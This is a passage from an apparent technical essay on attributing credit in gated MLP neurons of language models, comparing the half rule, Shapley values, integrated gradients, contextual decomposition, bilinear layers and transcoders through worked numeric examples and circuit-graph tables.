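Each sentence serves as the other's reference. On real activations, the two terms reproduced the difference with a relative error of $7.4\times10^{-8}$.

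Gemma-2 needs a third term because its extra normalisation step multiplies the layer's output by a factor $s$ that differs between the sentences. Vicidomini applied the identity first to the product of $s$ and the layer's projected output, and then to the product of gate and up within that output. The resulting terms for gate, up and normalisation matched the measured difference to $5.0\times10^{-7}$. They are not quite three-player Shapley values, because they depend on the order in which the factors are split. By calculation, the gate and up terms each differ from the three-player value by $\Delta g\,\Delta u\,\Delta s/12$ per neuron. This difference is small when the sentences are similar.

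The study's tables report the results of an intervention rather than the gate and up terms themselves. In the three layers after the peak, Vicidomini replaced one branch at the final token with its average over the true and false versions of the sentence. This removes the difference between the versions from that branch and leaves the other branch alone. If $g$ is fixed at $\bar g$ in both runs, the identity reduces the output difference within a layer to exactly $\bar g\odot\Delta u$, the up term. The table gives the AUC at the end of the three layers, for 250 sentence pairs, and how much each replacement raised it.

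| Model | AUC, unmodified | Gate averaged | Up branch averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.712 | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.793 | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.740 | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.765 | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.574 | +0.113 | +0.103 |

In six of the seven models, averaging the up branch restored two to eight times as much separation as averaging the gate. In the seventh, TinyLlama, the gate had a slightly larger effect. Vicidomini concludes that the up branch carries the write towards falsehood. The sampling error of a single AUC is about 0.022, so the smallest gate effects may be noise, but the consistent direction across six models is fairly good evidence. The changes in AUC measure how well a newly fitted direction separates the sentences up to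 three layers later. They are not shares of credit, and they need not sum to any particular total.

Averaging the gate reading before the activation function, rather than averaging the gate branch after it, reversed the sign of the result, because the SiLU of an average is not the average of the SiLU values. The split doesn't extend to mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Tokens from the two sentences may go to different experts, which would leave no common set of neurons for computing Δg and Δu.

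### From branches to sources

A circuit graph needs a credit for each source, and a source may feed both branches. Achtibat and colleagues relate one of their LRP rules to Shapley values, and a short derivation connects the half rule to Shapley values for a gated neuron.

Let source $i$ add $a_i$ to the gate reading and $b_i$ to the up reading. Freeze sigmoid(a) at its value $s$ on the actual run, and use zero as the reference. A coalition $S$ then produces

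$$v(S) = s\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\in S}b_j\Big) = \sum_{i\in S} s\,a_ib_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}} s\,(a_ib_j + a_jb_i).$$

Each term in the first sum needs only one source. Each term in the second needs two, and no term needs three or more. The Shapley value therefore gives a source its own term and half of every interaction term it takes part in:

$$\phi_i = s\,a_ib_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}s\,(a_ib_j + a_jb_i) = \tfrac12\,s\,(a_i\,b + a\,b_i).$$

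The last expression is the half rule's credit for source $i$. One half is the only fixed share that agrees with the Shapley value of the frozen neuron. This justifies the half rule more firmly than conservation does, since every fixed share satisfies conservation. The closed formula also makes the Shapley value quick to compute, because it replaces the sum over coalitions.

The midpoint identity extends the half rule to other references. The gate branch's credit is $\Delta g\,\bar u$, and one can divide it among the sources in proportion to their changes in the gate reading:

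$$\mathrm{credit}_i = \bar u\,\frac{\Delta g}{\Delta a}\,\Delta a_i + \bar g\,\Delta b_i.$$

These credits sum exactly to the change in the activation. If Δa is zero, the tangent slope replaces the ratio. With a zero reference, Δg/Δa becomes the secant slope and the formula becomes the half rule. For the P and Q neuron with reference readings of 1.9 and 2.9, P gets 0.32 and Q gets 0.17, for a total of 0.492. RelP's rules gave a total of 0.220. The extension requires a forward pass on each prompt but only one backward pass. It makes the credits exact only at the gated neurons. Attention patterns and normalisation divisors also differ between prompts, so freezing them would still cause errors.

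### When the sigmoid may change

The proof depends on the frozen sigmoid. In the real neuron, a coalition that leaves out some of the gate's sources also changes sigmoid(a). Interactions among three or more sources then appear, and the half rule no longer gives the Shapley value.

In the earlier version of the P and Q neuron where P consists of two attention heads, the heads add 4 and −2 to the gate reading. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.881, the second head and Q together produce −5.28. In the real neuron, they produce only −0.72, because a gate reading of −2 nearly closes the gate. The Shapley values under the real SiLU are 3.96 for the first head, −2.29 for the second and 3.61 for Q, while the half rule gives 5.28, −2.64 and 2.64.

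Both sets of credits sum to 5.28, but in the Shapley set the two heads together get only 1.68, whereas P got 2.64 as a single source. Splitting P has moved 0.96 of credit to Q, though nothing about Q or the neuron has changed. A researcher who uses exact Shapley values must therefore justify the choice of units, such as whole layers, heads or neurons. The half rule, like any fixed share, avoids this problem.

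Exact Shapley values have an advantage for closed gates, though. Source R adds −8 to the gate reading, so P, Q and R together give readings of −6 and 3 and an activation of −0.04. The half rule gave R a credit of −0.03, whereas the Shapley values from zero are 0.87 for P, 0.86 for Q and −1.78 for R. R gets a large negative credit because in a third of the orders it is added last and cuts the activation from 5.28, the value with P and Q alone, almost to zero. The frozen version doesn't capture this effect because it keeps the gate nearly shut in every coalition, even those without R.

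### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves all inputs in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the actual values $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The integrated-gradients credits sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Gradient-times-input uses the gradient only at the end of the path, where each factor of a product already has its full value, so it counts a product of two factors twice. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the path.

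For the P and Q neuron, the readings at time $t$ are $2t$ and $3t$. The calculation gives

$$\text{P: } \int_0^1 2\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(2t)\cdot 3t\,dt = 2.94, \qquad \text{Q: } \int_0^1 3\,\mathrm{SiLU}(2t)\,dt = 2.34.$$

The sum is 5.28, but the split is no longer equal. SiLU starts with a slope of 0.5 and steepens, so the gate branch lags behind the up branch. Halfway along the path, the up branch has reached half of its final value and the gate branch only 41%. The gate gets more of the credit because more of its increase comes late, when the up branch is large, while each step of the up branch is multiplied by a gate that is still small. In a purely bilinear neuron, the branches would rise together and get 3 each. If the straight line is drawn between the branch values instead of the readings, the credits are also equal here, and for any reference they match the midpoint identity exactly.

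The Shapley value doesn't reflect this curvature because it evaluates the neuron only with each reading fully on or fully off. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each player into $m$ equal parts and calculating the Shapley value with the parts as players. As $m$ grows, the paths produced by adding the parts in random order concentrate around the straight line used by integrated gradients, so the result approaches that of integrated gradients. In the P and Q neuron, the gate's share is 2.64 with one part, 2.79 with two, 2.87 with four and 2.90 with eight, approaching 2.94.

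This also explains why integrated gradients stay consistent when a source is split. The two heads with gate contributions of 4 and −2 get 5.88 and −2.94, which sum to P's 2.94, and Q keeps its 2.34. For the same reason, Sundararajan and Najmi call integrated gradients "a bit more principled" in an example where the function is the cube of the sum of two inputs. With inputs of 5 and 1, the output is 216. Integrated gradients split it in the same ratio as the inputs, into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

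Axioms alone don't settle the choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that with continuous inputs, infinitely many methods satisfy the four Shapley properties. Adding a requirement of proportionality singles out integrated gradients. Requiring instead that increasing an input never lower its credit, when the function rises with that input, singles out Baseline Shapley. Both results also require that credits not depend on the units of the inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients, but each set has to include something that rules out the Shapley value.

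Even symmetry does not single out the straight line if mixtures of paths are allowed. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also conserve credit but may treat symmetric inputs unequally. The straight line is the only single path that always treats them equally, but *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that a mixture of paths can too. The Shapley value of two factors is such a mixture, the average of the path that moves the gate first and the path that moves the up branch first.

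When applied to a whole network, both methods depend only on the function it computes, so the order in which it multiplies its factors doesn't matter. Applying the Shapley value layer by layer makes the order matter again. When You and colleagues tested integrated gradients on their two equivalent networks with different multiplication orders, it passed where *AttnLRP* had failed. Yet its credits had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing inputs one at a time, which suggests that consistency between implementations doesn't ensure that credits predict the effects of removal.

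### Which question does the reference ask?

The choice of reference can affect the shares more than the choice of rule. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients give each factor ½ when the reference is (0, 0), but give everything to $x_2$ when the reference is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs from that reference. The midpoint identity gives the following for the P and Q neuron.

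| Reference readings (gate, up) | Credit to gate | Credit to up | Change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): zero | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| (−1, 1): a typical state | 4.06 | 1.49 | 5.55 |
| (0, 3): a prompt without P | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| (2, 0): a prompt without Q | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

Some of the earlier rules are exact for particular references. Freezing the gate gives the credits in the last row, where the gate is the same in both runs. Freezing the up branch with the secant slope gives the credits in the third row. It is a mistake to use these credits for a different comparison.

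With a zero reference, the shares account for the activation relative to no activation at all. But a working model's residual stream is never all zeros, and a gate reading of zero may not be typical of the neuron.

A mean reference is used to explain why an activation differs from the usual one. The complication is that the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose a neuron has $g=2$ and $u=4$ on half of all prompts, and zero for both on the rest. Its average activation is 4, but its average branch values are 1 and 2, whose product is 2. On a prompt where the activation is 8, using the average branch values as the reference gives each branch a credit of 3. These credits sum to 6, but the activation exceeds its mean by only 4. Calculating the credits against each type of prompt separately and then averaging them gives each branch 2, for the correct total of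 4. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this procedure for Shapley values, with references drawn at random from a distribution.

When the reference is a counterfactual prompt, the shares account for the difference between two specific cases, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Anything the prompts have in common gets no credit, even if the neuron depends on it. This is often useful for a sparse circuit, but the resulting graph may omit parts that the behaviour depends on in both cases.

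In the closed-gate example, the choice of reference changes even the sign of R's credit. From a zero reference, integrated gradients give R +0.48, as if it had raised the activation. The straight path scales P, Q and R together, so the gate reading is negative all the way and the path never reaches the state with P and Q present and R absent. Over most of the path, making the gate reading more negative brings the negative activation closer to zero, which counts as a positive contribution. With a reference prompt that lacks only R, both methods give R the full −5.33, because only R differs and conservation requires the credits to sum to the change in activation.

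A counterfactual reference also works when R is made up of eight attention heads that each add −1 and each look negligible when ablated alone. If all eight contributions are absent on the reference prompt, both methods give each head one eighth of the change, or −0.67, by symmetry.

### Cost, and what moves along the path

Exact Shapley values for $n$ players require the payoff of all $2^n$ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible for more than about 20 players, and 20 players already form over a million coalitions. For a single neuron, each coalition takes only two sums and a product, but a circuit may have hundreds of sources, and attributing the model's final output requires running the model for every coalition. Sampling random orders of the players gives an unbiased estimate whose error halves when the number of samples quadruples.

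Integrated gradients need one backward pass for each step along the path. Arora and colleagues use ten, while RelP needs only one. The accuracy of ten steps depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. The formula Arora and colleagues use takes it at the end. If R moves the gate reading from 2 to −6, ten such steps give −4.01, a quarter short of the true −5.33. Taking the gradients at the middle of each step gives −5.32.

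The method was designed for a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to internal components in several ways. Arora and colleagues compare three. Conductance, due to Dhamdhere and colleagues, interpolates the inputs and follows the component as it responds:

$$\mathrm{cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt.$$

IG-inputs, from Hanna and colleagues, uses the same path but averages the gradient and then multiplies the average by the component's total change. This is an approximation unless the component changes at a steady rate. IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues, interpolates the component's own activation instead of the inputs.

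The differences are easy to calculate for the P and Q neuron. The two branches are the components, and the activation is the output. The two readings are the inputs to interpolate, and the reference is zero.

| Variant | Gate | Up | Total (activation 5.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| IG-inputs | 2.64 | 2.34 | 4.99 |
| IG-activations, one branch at a time | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
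| IG-activations, both branches together | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

IG-inputs loses 6% of the credit because the gate branch doesn't rise steadily. IG-activations moves one branch at a time while the other stays at its full value, so the double count returns. Integrating the gradient along a single component's own path gives exactly the change in output from overwriting that component, so with enough steps the variant reproduces activation patching. This is useful for ranking nodes, since it avoids the errors of a single gradient, but it doesn't divide the output among them. Arora and colleagues' formula for IG edge weights also moves one source while the rest stay fixed, so it would assign the whole activation to the edge from P and again to the edge from Q.

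## Keeping gate and up sources in pairs

All the rules so far give each source one number. But an interaction term doesn't belong to any single source, so one can instead record it undivided, as the joint contribution of one source acting through the gate and another acting through the up branch.

### Multiplying out the neuron

Let source $i$ add $a_i$ to the gate reading and $b_i$ to the up reading, and hold sigmoid(a) at its value $s$ on the actual run. The activation is then a product of two sums, which multiplies out to

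$$h = s\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big) = \sum_i\sum_j s\,a_i\,b_j.$$

Each term has a gate source $i$ and an up source $j$, which may be the same component. Suppose a token embedding, an attention head and an earlier neuron feed a gated neuron. They add 1, 2 and −1 to its gate reading and 1, −1 and 3 to its up reading. The readings are 2 and 3, as they were for P and Q, so the activation is again 5.28.

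| Gate source | Up: embedding (1) | Up: head (−1) | Up: earlier neuron (3) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1) | 0.88 | −0.88 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Head (2) | 1.76 | −1.76 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Earlier neuron (−1) | −0.88 | 0.88 | −2.64 | −2.64 |
| Column total | 1.76 | −1.76 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The nine terms sum exactly to the activation. The largest pairs the head, which opens the gate, with the earlier neuron, which supplies what passes through it. In the "review" neuron, the corresponding term would link the source that indicated a verb with the source that favoured the word. A graph with that link would show why the neuron promotes "review" and why it does so at this point in the sentence.

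Keeping the sources in pairs makes the graph more complicated, because each term joins three nodes (the gate source, the up source and the neuron), whereas an ordinary edge joins two. With $n$ sources there are $n^2$ terms, so a neuron with a thousand sources has a million of them.

For one neuron, every entry in the table equals its row total times its column total, divided by the activation. Two ordinary edges per source, one labelled "gate" and one labelled "up", therefore hold the same information as the table in $2n$ numbers. For a whole layer, however, adding the neurons' tables, each weighted by that neuron's effect on the metric, gives a table whose row and column totals no longer determine its entries.

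The table is also exact only for the run that produced it. Removing the embedding would delete the five entries in its row and column, which sum to 3.52, but the actual activation would fall by 3.82 because the gate reading would drop to 1, which would change the sigmoid.

### Collapsing the table to one score per source

The earlier rules reduce this table to a list in different ways. Assigning each term to its gate source gives the row totals, which are the credits under a frozen up branch with the secant slope. Assigning each term to its up source gives the column totals, which are the credits under a frozen gate. The half rule splits each term equally between its two sources.

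| How the table is collapsed | Equivalent rule | Embedding | Head | Earlier neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row totals | Up branch frozen | 2.64 | 5.28 | −2.64 | 5.28 |
| Column totals | Gate frozen | 1.76 | −1.76 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Half of each | Half rule | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.32 | 5.28 |
| Row plus column | Gradients with secant slope | 4.40 | 3.52 | 2.64 | 10.57 |
| Row plus column, self-pair counted once | Removing the source, sigmoid frozen | 3.52 | 5.28 | 5.28 | 14.09 |

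The half rule ranks the embedding first, although the largest term by far involves only the head and the earlier neuron. Those two each have a large positive total in one role and a negative total in the other, and these partly cancel when averaged. Freezing a branch avoids the averaging but reports only one role, so the head's credit is 5.28 or −1.76 depending on which branch one freezes. A researcher can't identify the pair behind the largest term from any one of these lists.

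Shapley values and integrated gradients for the real neuron don't come from this table, because those methods let the sigmoid vary.

### Where path expansion stops

Pairs also arise when one tries to follow complete paths through a network. If two layers are linear, with matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and each adds its output to the residual stream, the result multiplies out into four paths:

$$(I+A_2)(I+A_1)x = x + A_1x + A_2x + A_2A_1x.$$

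In path expansion, the input to two layers can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both. This works for attention layers if one holds the attention patterns fixed. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, says that an earlier mathematical framework for transformer circuits left out MLP layers because they could not be linearised.

Sharkey extends the expansion to a bilinear layer, which has no activation function. In a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer, the MLP's output has four kinds of term: the token embeddings feed both input matrices directly, a head feeds the first matrix and the embeddings feed the second, the embeddings feed the first and a head feeds the second, or heads feed both. With 12 heads, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, one for each ordered pair of the 13 sources.

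With more layers, a term becomes a tree instead of a path, because each gated neuron on the way back to the tokens has two branches to follow. After ten gated layers, a tree can have 1,024 leaves. Gradient-times-input with plain gradients counts a term once for every leaf, so it can multiply credit by 1,024.

A SwiGLU neuron multiplies the product $ab$ by a further factor, sigmoid(a). Sharkey's discussion of ordinary MLPs shows why this factor is awkward. One can write any activation function as its input times a ratio, the output divided by the input, but computing the ratio requires first running the non-linear computation it is supposed to explain. For SiLU, this ratio is sigmoid(a), the secant slope. Expanding a gated neuron into pairs of gate and up sources explains the product $ab$ but takes the ratio as given.

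### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, dealt with cross terms by convention. In their method, contextual decomposition, one chooses a group of inputs, such as a phrase, and splits every value inside an LSTM into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves anything else. A product of gate and signal then expands to

$$(\beta_g+\gamma_g)(\beta_u+\gamma_u) = \underbrace{\beta_g\beta_u}_{\text{phrase}} + \underbrace{\beta_g\gamma_u + \gamma_g\beta_u + \gamma_g\gamma_u}_{\text{rest}}.$$

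All terms that mix the phrase with its surroundings count towards the rest. Biases follow a separate convention, in which a phrase term times a bias counts towards the phrase but a bias times a bias does not.

In the table of pairs, the group's score is the sum of the entries whose gate and up sources are both in the group. The head alone scores −1.76, the earlier neuron alone −2.64, and the two as a group 1.76. The group's score exceeds the sum of the individual scores by 6.17, which is the interaction between the two sources. This comparison recovers interactions that a list of single scores omits.

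Murdoch and colleagues divide each activation function's output among its inputs, much as the Shapley value does, instead of freezing the sigmoid. If two heads add 4 and −2 to the gate reading, both methods split SiLU(2) between the heads. Applied to SiLU, the Murdoch method would give them 2.96 and −1.20, while freezing the sigmoid gives 3.52 and −1.76.

In restaurant and business reviews containing the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The existing methods consistently scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition's result fits the convention, which excludes the effect of "used to be" from the score for "my favorite". On film reviews, contextual decomposition's scores for single words had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier,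 compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the remaining methods.

Assigning every cross term to the rest is still a choice. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies how credit is divided between a group and its interactions as a source of approximation error. For a gated neuron, the consequences can be severe. P and Q each feed only one branch, so each scores zero alone, and only the two together score 5.28. Freezing a branch misses one of the two sources, and contextual decomposition applied to one source at a time misses both. Trying every group would find them, but it would take exponential computation, as exact Shapley values do.

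In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers. They split an attention head's output into its mean, which went to γ, and its deviation from the mean, which went to β, and tracked both parts forward. When queries multiply keys or attention weights multiply values, only products of two β parts stay in β. To build a circuit, they repeatedly picked the heads whose β part was largest relative to the γ part at the target.

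Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had worked out by hand, two in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer toy model. Averaged over the tasks, a head from the manual circuit outranked a head from outside it about 97% of the time, and a search took seconds. The circuits contain only attention heads, since Hsu and colleagues left MLPs to future work, and neither model has gated layers. The experiments therefore show that the convention can work well for the products in attention, but they don't cover the case where P and Q both disappear.

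### Bilinear layers

If a model had bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU, one could read the pair terms from its weights. Suppose the layer's input is a sum of feature directions $f_i$ with strengths $z_i$. For a neuron with input vectors $w$ and $v$, a pair term is

$$a_i b_j = z_i z_j\,(w\cdot f_i)(v\cdot f_j).$$

The factor in the last two brackets is the same for every input. SwiGLU would add a factor of sigmoid(a), which varies with the input.

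In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) collect these coefficients into an interaction matrix for each output direction. They keep only its symmetric part, because the antisymmetric part always contributes zero. This merges the term with source $i$ in the first branch and $j$ in the second with the term that has them reversed. The order doesn't matter, because swapping the two input vectors of a bilinear neuron leaves its output unchanged. In a bilinear version of the three-source neuron, the head and the earlier neuron have terms of 2 · 3 = 6 and (−1) · (−1) = 1, which merge into a single undirected link of 7. Biases can be included as an extra source whose strength is always 1.

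The next step is to rewrite the matrix as a sum of squares. With eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, the output in the chosen direction is

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot x)^2.$$

For a single product, the idea is the algebraic identity $ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$, so 2 · 3 = 6.25 − 0.25. The eigenvectors don't interact, but several sources may still write along the same one, and their credit has to be divided. This is easier for a square because its two factors are the same reading, so any fixed split of credit between them gives the same answer. Adding up the results gives the half rule. In the bilinear P and Q neuron, the first square gives P 2.5 and Q 3.75, and the second gives P 0.5 and Q −0.75, for a total of 3 each. The half rule is therefore much less arbitrary for a bilinear neuron than for SwiGLU, where the sigmoid depends only on the gate.

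Pearce and colleagues give an example from a six-layer bilinear model with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, to break the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers into features. One output feature activates after negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest pair terms link features for negation words with features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so the feature behaves like an AND gate, as the P and Q neuron does. An approximation using only two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation when the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it doesn't show how often the method finds circuits this clear.

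Bilinear layers cost little in small models. Trained for the same number of passes over the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama-1.1B by replacing its activation function with

$$a\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta a)$$

and gradually lowering β from 1 to 0, at which point the sigmoid is always one half. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with its gates intact. Conversion changes the weights, however, so the pair terms describe the converted model. They don't establish how the original SwiGLU model produced its answers.

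### Tracing the selection score

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tracks branches without recording pairs. It treats both attention and MLP layers as lookups, in which a selection score determines how strongly the layer uses each stored value. For a neuron in an ordinary MLP, the score is its single reading and the value is its output vector. The paper's method, UNPACK, divides a layer's credit among its neurons, then divides each neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to what they added to the reading. The output vector receives no credit because it is a fixed set of weights.

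In attention, the query, key and value all depend on earlier components. UNPACK gives each of these branches one third of the credit and labels every path with the branches it took. Equal thirds are a fixed-share rule, like halves for two factors, and the arithmetic doesn't favour either over other splits. The labels are more informative because they separate results that a single score per source would merge. In GPT-2 small, for example, one group of heads is known to steer another through the second group's queries. Among components above the first layer, UNPACK ranked a head from the steering group top when it followed the queries and only tenth when it followed the keys.

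UNPACK's experiments cover GPT-2 small and Pythia models, which have ordinary MLPs. Applying it to a gated neuron would require choosing how to divide credit between the gate and up branches. One option is to treat the gate as the selection score and give it all the credit, which amounts to freezing the up branch. Another is to treat the up reading as part of the value and give both branches equal weight, as in attention, which brings back the half rule. Labelled gate and up edges would still preserve the whole table for each neuron if the method kept the full row and column totals.

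A safeguard in UNPACK would interfere with that. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum inflates the shares, so the method never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of their absolute values. For gate contributions of 1, 2 and −1, it would divide by 3.2 instead of 2, and the shares would sum to 62.5%. But some such limit seems necessary, because removing UNPACK's in a test on 15 prompts reduced the token rankings to roughly chance.

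### Replacing the layer

Transcoders avoid the product altogether. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wide layer to imitate an MLP layer's output while keeping few of its units active:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream through one input vector and writes to it through one output vector. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature's reading is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its output vector with the later feature's input vector. These contributions add, so there is no product to divide among the earlier features.

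In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, so each feature's reading is an exact sum of its incoming edges in the graph. Attention still contains products, and because these are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added these interactions to the graphs.

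For MLP layers, the gate's role passes into the learned weights. Consider a feature that contributes

$$5.28\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{a}{2}+\tfrac{b}{3}-1\big).$$

It matches the P and Q neuron in all four cases of the original table: 5.28 with both sources present and 0 otherwise. P and Q each add 1 to its reading, so their edges are equal. But

$$5.28\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{3a}{2}+\tfrac{b}{3}-3\big)$$

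matches the same four cases, and there P's edge is three times as large as Q's. Other inputs can tell the features apart. With P at half strength the neuron outputs 2.19, while the first feature gives 2.64 and the second gives 0. The training data therefore influence how credit is divided, and the researcher no longer chooses the shares directly. In neither case can the graph show that P acted through the gate.

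The imitation is also imperfect. If both readings double, the neuron's activation rises to 23.57, but the first feature reaches only 15.85, because a ReLU feature grows linearly while the product grows roughly quadratically. A gated neuron can also write in either direction along its output vector, whereas a feature can write in only one. A real transcoder uses many features to reduce these errors. Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error to the graph as error nodes, which restore the correct output for the prompt. These nodes have no incoming edges, so credit that reaches them can't be traced further back.

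When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, without error correction, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it was harder than average. Correcting the errors makes the outputs match exactly but doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is the same. When they perturbed features in the original model, the effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

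Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, provide software for building these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with gated layers. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its credit comes from error nodes. Even when the errors are small, the graph represents the substitute layer rather than the model's own MLP. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes transcoders as "circumventing MLPs entirely". This helps researchers who want readable features, but explaining what the model's own gated neurons did still requires dividing credit for each product between its gate and up sources or keeping those sources in pairs.

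## How each rule changes a circuit graph: a worked example

The examples so far apply each rule to a single neuron. A circuit graph connects neurons in sequence, so the way a rule splits credit at one product also changes how much credit reaches earlier products. Two gated neurons and four sources are enough to show how much the resulting graphs can differ.

### Four sources and two gates

Source A adds 2 to the gate reading of neuron N1, and source B adds 3 to its up reading. N1 feeds the gate of a second neuron, N2, and source C adds 1 to N2's up reading. Source D bypasses both neurons and adds 2 straight to the output $y$. Both neurons are bilinear, which keeps the numbers round:

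$$N_1 = A\cdot B = 6, \qquad N_2 = N_1\cdot C = 6, \qquad y = N_2 + D = 8.$$

The calculation below gives each source's credit from a zero reference.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum (output 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Half rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Up branch frozen | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients, whole graph | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
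| Zero ablation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Under the half rule, N2 passes 3 of its 6 units of credit to C and 3 to N1, which then passes 1.5 each to A and B. Freezing the gates sends all 6 to C, so N1, A and B get none. Freezing the up branches sends all 6 to N1 and then to A. Plain gradients match zero ablation exactly, because the output is linear in each source when the others are fixed. They would stop matching if one source fed both branches of a neuron, or if the gates used SiLU.

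D gets a credit of 2 under every rule because no product lies between it and the output. Its share of the total credit, however, is 10% under plain gradients and 25% under the rules that conserve credit.

Multiplying the graph out and keeping the sources together, as in the pairwise approach, gives only two terms, $ABC = 6$ and $D = 2$. They sum to the output, and each equals the drop in output when that term is removed. Separate scores for A, B and C cannot have both properties.

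### Halving at each layer is not the Shapley value

The half rule gives the Shapley value at one bilinear neuron, but not over two. A, B and C are interchangeable in the product $ABC$, so the Shapley value gives them 2 each. The half rule gives C twice as much as A because it halves A's credit twice and C's only once.

As with three factors inside one neuron, the order of multiplication affects the credits. If N1 multiplied B by C, and N2 multiplied the result by A, the output would still be 8, but the half rule would give 3 to A and 1.5 to C. Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same objection to Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists other layer-by-layer methods, including DeepLIFT and Deep ShapNets, whose estimates of the whole-model Shapley value are biased.

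Integrated gradients over the whole graph show the split N2 would have needed. As all the sources increase together from zero, N2's gate branch receives 4 units of credit and its up branch receives 2. The gate branch gets two thirds because two of the three sources lie behind it, which a rule that uses only information from N2 cannot take into account.

The gap widens with depth. In a chain of $k$ gated neurons, each with a fresh source on its up branch, the first source gets a share of $1/(k+1)$ under the Shapley value and $1/2^k$ under the half rule. With ten neurons, those shares are 1/11 and 1/1,024.

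### What pruning leaves

Suppose a researcher now deletes every edge that carries less than 1.8 units of credit and, following Arora and colleagues, every neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. The last column of the table gives the output when every source outside the pruned graph is set to zero.

| Rule | Edges left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | A→N1, B→N1, N1→N2, C→N2, N2→output, D→output | 8 |
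| Half rule | C→N2, N2→output, D→output | 2 |
| Gate frozen | C→N2, N2→output, D→output | 2 |
| Up branch frozen | A→N1, N1→N2, N2→output, D→output | 2 |
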